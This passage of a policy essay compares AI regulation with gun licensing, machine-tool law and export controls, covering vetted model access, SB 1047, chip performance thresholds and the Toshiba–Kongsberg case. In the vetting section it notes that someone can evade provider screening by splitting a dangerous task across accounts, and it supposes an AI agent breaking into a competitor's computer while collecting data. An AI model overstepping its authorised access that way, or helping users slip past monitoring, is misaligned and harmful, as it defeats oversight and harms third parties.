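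If the barrier does fall, wide possession of AI models will not help much. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and a person with a model can't stop a virus the way a person with a gun might stop a shooter. Scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and the first thoroughly tested vaccines reached the public that December. That was very fast, but well over a million people died in the meantime. AI may speed up the design of the next vaccine, but factories will still have to make the doses and nurses will still have to give them to billions of people.

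So the gun slogan may be half right about hacking but is mostly wrong about pandemics, and a single model can be capable of both. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models itself, takes this problem seriously in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It is researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, which might produce a model that is excellent at programming but very poor at virology. It also proposes supporting defenders and releasing models in stages. Unlike licensing, staged release eventually gives everyone the model, starting with the people who have to fix vulnerabilities.

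### When the weapon can be copied

Gun licensing can still work when one approved owner sells a rifle to a criminal, because the criminal gets only that rifle. A similar system for model weights would fail if a single approved holder leaked them, since everyone would then have the model.

If a government licensed 100 laboratories to hold the weights of a dangerous model, and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance that none leaked would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of a leak that year. With ten laboratories, the chance of a leak would still be nearly 10% a year. The 1% is invented, and real leaks would not be independent, but adding careful holders weakens this system in a way that adding careful gun owners does not weaken gun licensing.

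Licensing people to *possess* weights is therefore a poor idea unless very few people hold licences, and then the scheme resembles nuclear law more than gun law. Licensing people to *use* a hosted model is far more promising, because the licence holder gets the model's answers but never its weights. The provider can also monitor use. A gun dealer meets the buyer once and normally learns nothing about where the gun goes, whereas Anthropic automatically screens requests to its models for hacking and biological weapons, as Newsroom America notes.

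That power requires every customer to let a company monitor their requests. Someone can also avoid detection by spreading a dangerous task over several accounts or companies so that each request looks innocent.

### Vetted customers

The nearest thing to a background check for AI appeared in 2026, designed by the AI companies themselves. In February OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security workers verify their identity and employers apply on behalf of their teams. Approved users get fewer refusals. In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, out of general release and gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The same month OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, only to organisations it had approved for legitimate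 research. Anthropic has also exempted vetted customers from some of its biology filters.

A filter alone was not enough because it would block far more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose 100 of ten million requests about software flaws come from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 honest ones, so roughly one blocked request in a thousand is malicious. To block fewer honest requests, the company can either loosen the filter and miss more attackers or find out who is asking.

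| | US dealer check | Australian gun licence | Vetted access to an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FBI, from records | State or territory police | The company selling the model |
| What the customer must show | Identity and no disqualifying record | A genuine reason and fitness to own a gun | Identity, and often a professional purpose |
| Later oversight | Very little | Renewals and storage rules | The company can monitor requests |
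| Withdrawal | Police must recover the gun | Police cancel the licence and recover the gun | The company closes the account |

Vetted access is closer to an Australian gun licence than to an American background check, because the customer often needs a reason as well as a clean record. That is probably a good sign, since gun permits have worked better than background checks at the point of sale. But the seller decides who gets vetted access, whereas the state decides who gets a gun licence. Bedor (2026), in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, suspects that "trusted users" will mean the most profitable customers, with AI companies controlling access and charging for it.

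The suspicion is reasonable even if everyone involved means well. A company loses money by turning away a large customer but not by turning away a student with no budget. It may also have to judge a competitor's application. For much the same reason, the United States took nuclear licensing away from the agency that promoted nuclear power. A government could publish the criteria, give rejected applicants a right of appeal, and let an independent body make the hard decisions, while leaving the models with the companies.

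A screening system for AI would also have to deal with people who shop around. Every gun dealer consults the same federal system, but no law gives AI companies a common list of people they have refused, so someone whom OpenAI turns away can try Anthropic or Google. A common list would close that gap, but it would reduce privacy, and a wrong entry could lead every company to refuse an honest researcher.

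Neither change would reach open-weight models. Like private gun sellers, the people who distribute these models don't have to check who is getting them, and they can supply unlimited copies. Newsroom America puts open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones. Vetting therefore gives defenders a head start of months on any particular capability, and whether that is enough depends on how quickly they patch their software.

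## Machine tools: regulating the use and not the tool

People can buy a lathe without giving a genuine reason for wanting one. Lathes are used to make gun barrels, yet governments that license every gun owner leave lathe owners almost entirely alone unless they break the law. Many opponents of AI licensing want the same treatment for AI models, which they see as tools useful to nearly everyone, including a few criminals.

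### One machine, many products

Unlike a hand-held power tool, a machine tool guides the path of the cut. In a lathe, the workpiece spins against a cutter that hardly moves, which produces round things such as shafts, screws and pins. In a milling machine, the cutter spins instead, which produces slots, flat faces and more complicated shapes. A computer program controls the movements of most modern machines. The manufacturer decides how large, fast and accurate the machine is, and the customer's program determines what it makes.

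Engines, surgical implants and rifle barrels all need holes, threads and curves cut very accurately in hard metal. Production Machining's *Locked and Loaded for Further Growth in Firearms Production* describes how easily a father and son, both named Len Zaiser, moved from making implants to making gun parts. They owned a medical implant company that cut bone screws on Tsugami lathes. They sold it, opened a gun-parts company called Azimuth Technology in Florida in 2012, and bought Tsugami lathes again, this time to make parts such as the firing pins of Glock pistols. Six milling machines from another maker arrived within two weeks and were making complex parts by the end of the third week.

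Azimuth did need federal licences to make and sell destructive devices such as grenade launchers, and another for military exports. These requirements applied because of the products, so the Zaisers could have kept cutting bone screws on the same lathes without any of the licences.

Industries shared machine tools long before computers controlled them. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) traces the tools through the manufacture of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars. A lathe for carving gunstocks also carved the wooden forms that shoemakers use, and lathes developed for bicycle wheel hubs later cut parts for locomotives. If a government had restricted these machines in 1850 to keep guns scarce, it would probably have delayed the sewing machine as well.

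### The EU's Machinery Regulation

Domestic law on machine tools mostly protects the people near them. For example, the European Union's new Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive and apply from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Some guides still give the original text's date of 14 January, which the EU later corrected, as IBF Solutions notes.

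The manufacturer has to work out how the machine could hurt someone, remove the danger through better design if possible, put guards around what remains, and warn the user about any danger the guards don't prevent. For lower-risk machines the manufacturer can check its own work, but some high-risk machines need an outside assessor, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains.

The manufacturer also has to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a phrase that EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230* quotes from the law's opening recitals. This means predictable human behaviour, such as a worker in a hurry reaching past a guard to clear a jam. It doesn't include making illegal guns, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't cover weapons. If a customer turns pistol barrels on a lathe in his garage, the police deal with him under firearms law.

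"Regulate the use and not the tool" therefore describes how the law treats crimes committed with machine tools, but not how it treats accidents. To prevent accidents, the law puts heavy duties on the toolmaker before the first sale, and an AI law that copied it would do the same to developers.

The EU already does this for AI inside machines, such as a camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, the technical rules for such systems will move from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to write them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* raises concerns about the two-year gap and argues that responsibility must stay "upstream", with the designers, and no one in this dispute thinks that factory workers should have to make the software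 safe.

### Pens, computers and factories

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard (2023) gave an early version of the case for treating AI models as tools. He was responding to proposals for safety standards and licences for frontier models. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers. It can't hurt anyone until someone uses it, he says, so developing one can't be harmful. He adds that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, whether a model, a computer or a pen, will never do harm.

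Howard argues that if the law demanded such a guarantee, a developer could only keep the model to itself and sell a restricted service. Only a few companies would have full models, and everyone else would have limited access. If AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing expect, those companies would have enormously more power than everyone else, and ruthless people would try to steal the weights or get promoted to the jobs that control them. Howard would instead regulate risky applications such as medicine, and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He concedes that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller than controlling every computer.

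The weak step in Howard's argument is the assumption that developers would have to guarantee their models can't be misused. No manufacturer can guarantee that a lathe will never take off a finger, but machinery law still requires guards. The law could likewise require developers to reduce the risk of misuse without requiring them to eliminate it. Howard's worry about concentrated power still applies, because developers might find even a modest duty easier to meet by keeping their models' weights private.

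Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar policy from economic history in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He is answering Ben Thompson's claim that a government will not tolerate a private company with something as powerful as a nuclear weapon. Patel replies that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including bombers, poison gas and eventually the nuclear bomb. Patel argues that, by Thompson's logic, governments could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused their terms. Free societies instead made rules about the particular weapons. Patel wants AI regulated the same way, with bans on destructive uses that would also be unacceptable from a human, such as cyberattacks, and laws to stop governments from building an AI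 surveillance state.

The history supports Patel less than it seems to. Nuclear controls start with the material, and inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Industrial societies left most factories alone, but for the worst weapons they usually wanted controls that applied well before the weapons were used.

Patel's position also assumes that several companies will have comparable models, so that none can dictate to everyone else. Patel agrees that if a single company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers and might take over the world, it shouldn't be a private one. Thompson and Patel therefore disagree more about how many competitors there will be than about principle.

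Patel also worries that officials could abuse terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security", which are vague enough to be used against a model that criticises the government's tariffs. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this plausible. Patel admits to not knowing how to design a regulator that would resist the temptation. This is a good argument for narrow rules that a court can check, whether they apply to the tool or its use.

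### Blenders in California

California nearly enacted a law that regulated the tool itself. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to assess the risks and be able to shut the model down, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the law review of Washington University in St. Louis. Prominent AI researchers were split, and Fortune (2024) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters and Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among its critics.

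Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, argued in Time that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker can't control which. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) argues that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small for most uses. The law might prevent some guided bombs, but it would also get rid of blenders and dialysis machines. Ng would rather check that blenders are safe and ban certain munitions, since nobody can tell from the motor whether a blender is safe.

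The example works well because a motor contributes very little to a bomb. Someone who has a motor still needs explosives, a guidance system and the knowledge to put them together. An AI model might supply much of that knowledge. Ng would need to show that models contribute as little to the harm as motors do, and whether they do depends on the model.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, defended the bill in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, pointing out that everyone takes liability for granted in cars, aeroplanes and medicine. Ng could reply that these are applications. The bill's final text was a better answer to him, because it did not hold developers responsible for every misuse. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent a few extreme harms, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, so a comparable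 law for motors would not affect blender makers. The state could sue developers who broke the rules.

*SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024), which objects to an earlier draft of the bill, compares a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, and warns that liability would leave such tools to big businesses with large legal teams. That draft also covered any model that performed as well as one above the compute threshold, however little it had cost. Legislators later dropped that clause and added the $100 million minimum, which exempted almost every small company.

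This largely met Howard's objection but strengthened another. In his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. It is hard to write a rule that spares small developers, as one based on cost does, and also covers small dangerous models, as one based on what a model can do does.

### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful argument that doesn't assume models are harmless. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examine where a defence against misuse can work. In one example, an attacker uses AI to trick an office worker into giving up a password. The attacker has the model read public profiles, pick a target and write a persuasive email. Each request looks innocent, and the model can't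 tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. A model that refused to write persuasive emails would annoy thousands of honest salespeople, while the attacker would find another way to ask.

They prefer defences at the point where an attack arrives, such as email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of the necessary materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI. Restricting who can have a powerful model, by contrast, relies on a single barrier that one leak can break.

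Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds a point about fairness. Limiting what AI companies may release burdens toolmakers and their honest customers, even though wrongdoers are a tiny minority. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out such limits, but they want a stronger justification for them, especially when the harm hasn't happened yet and a less restrictive measure would do.

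Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model has too little context to tell whether a use is harmful, although the company hosting it has more. But their plan relies on a lot of work by others. Hospitals have to patch their computers, governments have to find the money, and somebody has to make gene-synthesis companies check their orders. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little of this so far. If these outer defences are still missing when models become dangerous, the plan will offer little protection, even if it is right about where the defences should go.

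They are also less hostile to rules on developers than their reputation suggests. They support transparency requirements and reporting of harmful incidents, and they accept that briefly restricting access can help defenders prepare.

### Clark's factory

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also compares AI to industry but reaches a different conclusion. In March 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked him why private firms should be allowed to build something that Anthropic's own chief executive had compared to nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes "cars, micro scooters, animals, and nuclear weapons all at the same time" (Thompson, 2026, *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*). He said society has to decide how to govern the factory and what to do with its products.

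Clark would let the factory sell whatever society has decided people may have, and would find separate arrangements for valuable products that are too risky for general sale, such as advanced help with biology. He says Anthropic worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US warheads, to test its models' knowledge of nuclear technology and avoid releasing that knowledge to the public.

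Patel would stop people from using the bomb, while Clark would stop it from leaving the factory. Whose comparison is better depends on how the model reaches its users. Tsugami ships lathes and never sees the parts its customers make with them. A company that hosts its model is more like Azimuth, because it keeps the machine, takes the customer's order and delivers the finished part. American law requires shops to have a licence if they make guns for other people, even when the customer supplies the design. The tool comparison is therefore a much weaker argument against regulating hosted models than its supporters assume.

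The machine-tool analogy suits open-weight models better, since their developers release the model itself, though a lathe can't be copied like a file. Clark's picture happens to favour companies like Anthropic, which don't release their models' weights.

### What a lathe leaves to its user

A lathe does nothing until someone gives it a program and a piece of metal, whereas an AI agent might choose what to make, order the steel and look for a buyer. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that agents might even replace human actors.

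This is a problem for Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful. The claim is true of a file of weights on a disk, but developers connect agents to other software during training and testing, so an agent could do damage before it has any customers. Howard could call that a use, which would make the developer the user. The developer would then have to take precautions during development, which is roughly what the licensing proposals asked for.

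Laws on use also assume that there is a guilty user. If someone makes an illegal gun, a court can ask what he meant to do. But someone who tells an AI agent to collect market data may not have intended any crime if the agent breaks into a competitor's computer to get it, and the court can't imprison the agent. The law has to either expect more care from people who run agents or put responsibility on whoever built them.

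Skill matters even more, because the machine provides the precision but somebody still has to know how to make a firing pin. Azimuth's manufacturing manager says that people with little or no experience can learn to run a milling machine in a week. They can do this because more experienced colleagues write the programs.

A law that punishes people after they do harm can look effective for decades because hardly anyone is able to break it. Suppose that in a country of 100 million, one person in 100,000 would like to kill thousands of people, and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If the two are unrelated, 1,000 people have the wish, and the expected number who also have the skill is 0.1. The country is probably safe whatever its laws. If a tool then gives the skill to one person in 100, the expected number rises to ten. These figures are invented, and real attackers also need equipment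 and patience.

Lawmakers have already restricted a machine tool that supplied some of the skill. When companies started to sell small computer-controlled mills designed to finish gun parts at home, with ready-to-use programs, California banned their sale to most people. The 2022 law is very narrow, covering mills whose sole or main function is making guns but not ordinary ones. General-purpose AI models are harder to regulate because the skill to do harm comes in the same product as their other abilities.

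### Dynamite, fertiliser and encryption

Explosives are the clearest exception to the idea that industrial societies regulate only use. Miners, quarry owners and demolition crews need them, and nearly all of them are honest, but American buyers of explosives such as dynamite still need a federal licence or permit. EU law bars the general public from buying ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser and bomb ingredient, if it contains more than 16% nitrogen, though farmers can still get it. Sales of some machines are regulated too. American sellers of pill presses have to report sales to the Drug Enforcement Administration, because a press that makes vitamin tablets can also make fentanyl pills.

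These laws put some of the burden on honest buyers, which Narayanan and Kapoor object to in AI policy. Most people seem to accept this, because the buyers are easy to identify and everyone else hardly notices.

Governments have had less success restricting information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount in their follow-up, the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it to hide their messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

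Encryption is the best precedent for critics of AI controls, because a tool that was restricted turned out to be an excellent defence. It is a weaker precedent for agents, which might do a large part of the work of carrying out a plan, whereas encryption only hides the plan. There is a good case for treating a chatbot that repeats what is in the library like bomb-making instructions. An agent that could design a pathogen and order the ingredients would be closer to dynamite, though it cannot be weighed or locked away.

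### Whether rules freeze a technology

Even if some models should be restricted, the rules could do more harm than the models. Lawmakers might write the rules for today's technology and leave them in place for decades, or large companies might use the rules to keep out smaller competitors.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the favourite example of the first problem. *Boiler Wrecks* describes how Parliament, worried about steam engines of up to 14 tons on country roads, limited them to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The same limits later applied to motor cars weighing about a ton. Parliament scrapped them in 1896, and some commentators have blamed them for Britain's late start in the car industry. The rules were silly by the end, but they held back cars like Karl Benz's, which he patented in 1886, for only about ten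 years. Other things may explain why France and Germany did better.

SB 1047 would have had the opposite effect over time, gradually ceasing to cover AI rather than freezing it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a forecast that the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Because the law applied only to models that passed both its compute and cost thresholds, developers could soon have trained far above the compute threshold without spending enough to be covered.

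The history of American steamboats suggests that regulators can keep up with a technology if the law gives them the means. An 1838 act required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe", and boats kept exploding. In 1852 Congress specified materials and pressure tests, and required licences for pilots and engineers. In 1871 it created a national inspection service that could update the rules and limit the number of passengers. The law thus came to cover the boiler, the crew and the voyage. The evidence that it worked comes mainly from famous wrecks, not accident rates, so it is suggestive at best.

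Rules can also help a technology spread when people are unsure what is legal. Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry about regulators fixing categories too early, give two examples: an American law of 2000 that made electronic signatures valid, and the federal drone rules of 2016, after which the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Drones were also improving at the time, so the rules don't account for all of that growth.

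The 1906 meat inspection law gives the critics some support on the second problem. The largest American meatpackers opposed it at first, but supported it once they saw that a federal stamp would reassure customers and that taxpayers would pay the inspectors. Smaller rivals struggled more with the cost of complying. Ng suspects something similar in AI, and says that some companies with closed models have lobbied for rules that would hinder free competitors.

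If SB 1047 had favoured the big companies, though, more of them might have supported it. Fortune counts "a wide swath of Big Tech" among its opponents, alongside the start-ups. Their opposition isn't conclusive, because a company can oppose a law that would hurt its rivals more if it would also have to pay to comply. But it suggests that the effect on competition depends on the details. A licence that every developer needs before training a model would be a serious obstacle for a newcomer, unlike a safety plan that only the biggest spenders have to write.

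## Machine tools: export limits set by performance

Anyone can buy a very precise lathe and install it in a garage, but exporting it may require a government licence. Missiles, submarines and uranium centrifuges need accurate parts, so governments have restricted exports of the best machine tools since the early Cold War. They mostly use performance thresholds, and the United States now uses the same method for AI chips.

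### Axes and micrometres

Two groups of governments keep the main export-control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, covers conventional weapons and the dual-use goods that help to make them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers goods that could help to make a nuclear weapon. It agreed on its dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors found how much of Iraq's secret nuclear programme relied on imported equipment. Members of both groups write the entries into their own law, and each decides whether to license a sale.

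Both lists include criteria for a machine's axes, the directions in which it can move the cutter or the workpiece. A basic milling machine has three straight-line axes. A machine that also has two rotary axes, and can move all five at once, can follow a twisted surface such as a propeller blade without stopping for someone to reposition the part.

The lists measure precision differently. Wassenaar uses repeatability, which is how closely a machine returns to the same spot. A tester sends the machine to one point several times from the same direction and records where it stops. The repeatability at that point is four times the standard deviation of the stopping positions, and the axis is rated by its worst point. The NSG uses positioning accuracy, which is how far the machine stops from its programmed position. A machine that always stops at the same wrong spot is repeatable but not accurate.

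Wassenaar and the NSG apply different tests to a milling machine that can move three linear axes and one rotary axis together, with less than a metre of travel on each linear axis. Wassenaar lists the machine if its repeatability on any linear axis is 0.9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) or less. The NSG lists it if its accuracy on any linear axis is less than 6 micrometres. Smaller numbers are better on both measures.

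| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | 0.9 micrometres | 1.0 micrometres | 1.0 micrometres |
| Positioning accuracy | 5 micrometres | 5 micrometres | 7 micrometres |
| On the Wassenaar list? | Yes | No | No |
| On the NSG list? | Yes | Yes | No |

A and B differ in repeatability by 0.1 micrometres, about one seven-hundredth of the width of a human hair. No weapon becomes possible at 0.9 micrometres that was impossible at 1.0, but the limit has to be set somewhere, and an exporter can tell whether a machine falls within it without guessing what the customer plans to do. But manufacturers can also design machines to fall just outside the limit. Partly for this reason, a manufacturer whose model falls outside the Wassenaar limit by 0.7 micrometres or less has to confirm its figures every 18 months.

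### Suspicious customers

Machine C can still need a licence because of its buyer. Under the end-use controls of the United States, the European Union and many other governments, an exporter must apply if it knows that an unlisted machine is meant for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The government can also tell an exporter in writing to apply. American law treats awareness that such a use is highly probable as knowledge, so ignoring a warning sign, such as a bakery ordering a five-axis mill, doesn't protect a company.

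Sanctions can also set stricter limits for particular countries. One schedule of British sanctions law covers computer-controlled machine tools accurate to 30 micrometres, which is far less precise than the NSG's threshold of 6. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments stopped exports to Russia of nearly all computer-controlled machine tools, however crude.

End-use controls work only if officials want to know how the goods will be used. In the late 1980s Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned company in England, got licences to sell lathes to Iraq, with general engineering listed as their use. The lathes were going to arms factories, and British intelligence knew it. Prosecutors later charged three of the company's executives with deceiving the government, but the trial collapsed in 1992 after a former minister admitted that it had not been deceived.

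### Toshiba and Kongsberg

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran a stricter system, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members met in Paris to agree on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. Its most famous failure involved a sale of machine tools.

A Soviet trade agency wanted machines to shape ship propellers. Bubbles form and collapse on a badly shaped blade, and the noise can reveal a submarine. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines for about $17 million. They were big enough for a propeller 11 metres across. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls.

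CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis machine. Kongsberg gave the Norwegian authorities a similarly false description of the controls. Both governments relied on the paperwork, and the machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests. Lind and Mastanduno write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. One of France's excuses for those sales was that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits.

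CoCom learned of the deal from Kazuo Kumagai, not from an inspector. He had worked in Moscow for a trading company involved in it, and he wrote to the head of CoCom in December 1985 after falling out with his employer. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and then dropped the matter. The story became public only in 1987, after the United States pressed Japan and Norway with more evidence.

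Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban the whole company's products. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the next day. The law Congress passed in 1988 was milder. It barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years and restricted federal purchases from the parent companies. Japan tightened its export law. A Tokyo court gave two Toshiba Machine executives suspended sentences and fined the company two million yen, about $16,000. The time limit for prosecuting the original sale had passed, so the charges covered only later shipments.

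How much damage the sale did is much less clear. The dates don't fit very well with the usual account, repeated by Lind and Mastanduno, that the machines made Soviet submarines so quiet that NATO could no longer track them. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter in the late 1970s, and the first of the very quiet Akula class was launched in 1984, too soon after the machines arrived for them to explain much of its design. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union from the late 1960s, had probably helped show Soviet commanders how easily the US Navy could follow their submarines. Quietening a submarine also requires isolating its engines and pumps from the hull, which milling machines can't do. The Toshiba machines probably helped the Soviets make good propellers faster and in larger numbers, but the French machines may have done some of that already.

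### Lind and Mastanduno's three lessons

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for today's controls on China. The first is that control lists grow. CoCom's members meant to restrict only militarily important goods, but military technology was hard to separate from civilian technology, and each crisis brought calls to control more goods. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still trying to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. A longer list is harder to enforce and annoys more allies.

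The second lesson is that the target country gets much of what it wants anyway. By the early 1980s, around a thousand KGB agents were trying to steal foreign technology. Member countries also undermined the rules legally by asking for exceptions, which reached thousands a year in the 1970s. Under one exception, the American company Bryant Grinder sold the Soviets machines for grinding ball bearings, which probably made their missiles more accurate.

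Finally, export controls cause quarrels between allies. When Washington thought its allies were too lax, it outraged them by trying to apply its own rules to their companies. Keeping allies together is harder now because China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about a tenth of CoCom members' total trade. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals.

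CoCom may still have worked. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the restrictions on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. Both estimates came from officials with a policy to defend, and neither separates the effect of the controls from that of the Soviet economy. Lind and Mastanduno think the economy mattered more, since Soviet factories were bad at using the technology they obtained. Chinese companies are very good at this, so leaks may help China much more than they helped the Soviet Union.

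### A threshold for chips

The United States began to restrict exports of AI chips by performance in October 2022. The first threshold combined a chip's processing power with the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and could therefore be exported to China without a licence.

A year later officials rewrote the rule around a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800. The rule also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre, which stops a manufacturer from avoiding the threshold by selling one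 large chip as several small ones.

A lower band of controls on data-centre chips starts at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368. As with Machine C, this was just below the threshold, but the government could still require a licence, and it did so in April 2025. By August the Trump administration had reversed its position, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals.

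Crossing the line means only that the exporter has to apply for a license. Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China with a presumption of denial. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials now consider chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, if the exporter certifies that US supply is sufficient, has the chips tested in the United States and checks the customer. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 line.

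Performance limits suit machine tools better than chips. A hundred mills accurate to 20 micrometres won't produce a part that must be accurate to 2, but a developer who can't buy fast chips can connect a larger number of slow ones. Lind and Mastanduno quote an estimate that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That is expensive and wastes electricity, but the developer can still train the model. A limit on each chip's performance therefore makes computing more expensive without ruling out any particular result, so a regulator who wants to prevent a result has to count the chips as well.

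### Renting chips abroad

For years, a Chinese company could avoid the chip threshold by renting access to chips abroad. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to official opinions from 2009 and 2014, which treated cloud computing as a service, not an export. Engineers in Shanghai could use chips in Malaysia without any controlled item going to China.

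A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs American export controls, changed this on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This is an end-use control with a performance threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as a combined TPP of 12 million. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

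The threshold of 12 million equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 each. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 100 days on 39,000 H100s, but 14 years on 760. So the threshold is far below what a frontier developer needs for training, and it will also cover companies that rent chips to adapt existing models or to serve their users.

The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit, so a customer can't get around it by splitting a large order between two connected buildings. The customer might instead rent 700 chips in each of fifty unconnected buildings. That would be little use for a single training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it might work for answering users' questions, unless officials decided that dividing the questions among the centres counted as linking them.

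The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. These can run on the same chips as a language model, so somebody has to find out what the customer is computing. The customer can lie when a supplier asks, as Toshiba did about its exports.

Exporters also now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the companies file monthly reports. The November rule also removes an export category, never enforced, that the Biden administration had created for the weights of some AI models. Weights are easier to send abroad than the equipment the rule covers.

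### Smuggled chips

The most prominent suspected smuggling case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. It bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). The old rules allowed this kind of business, but US officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips into China, which the rules prohibited. The investigation began in 2024, and officials made an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia says it cut the company off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that more chips arrived afterwards, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

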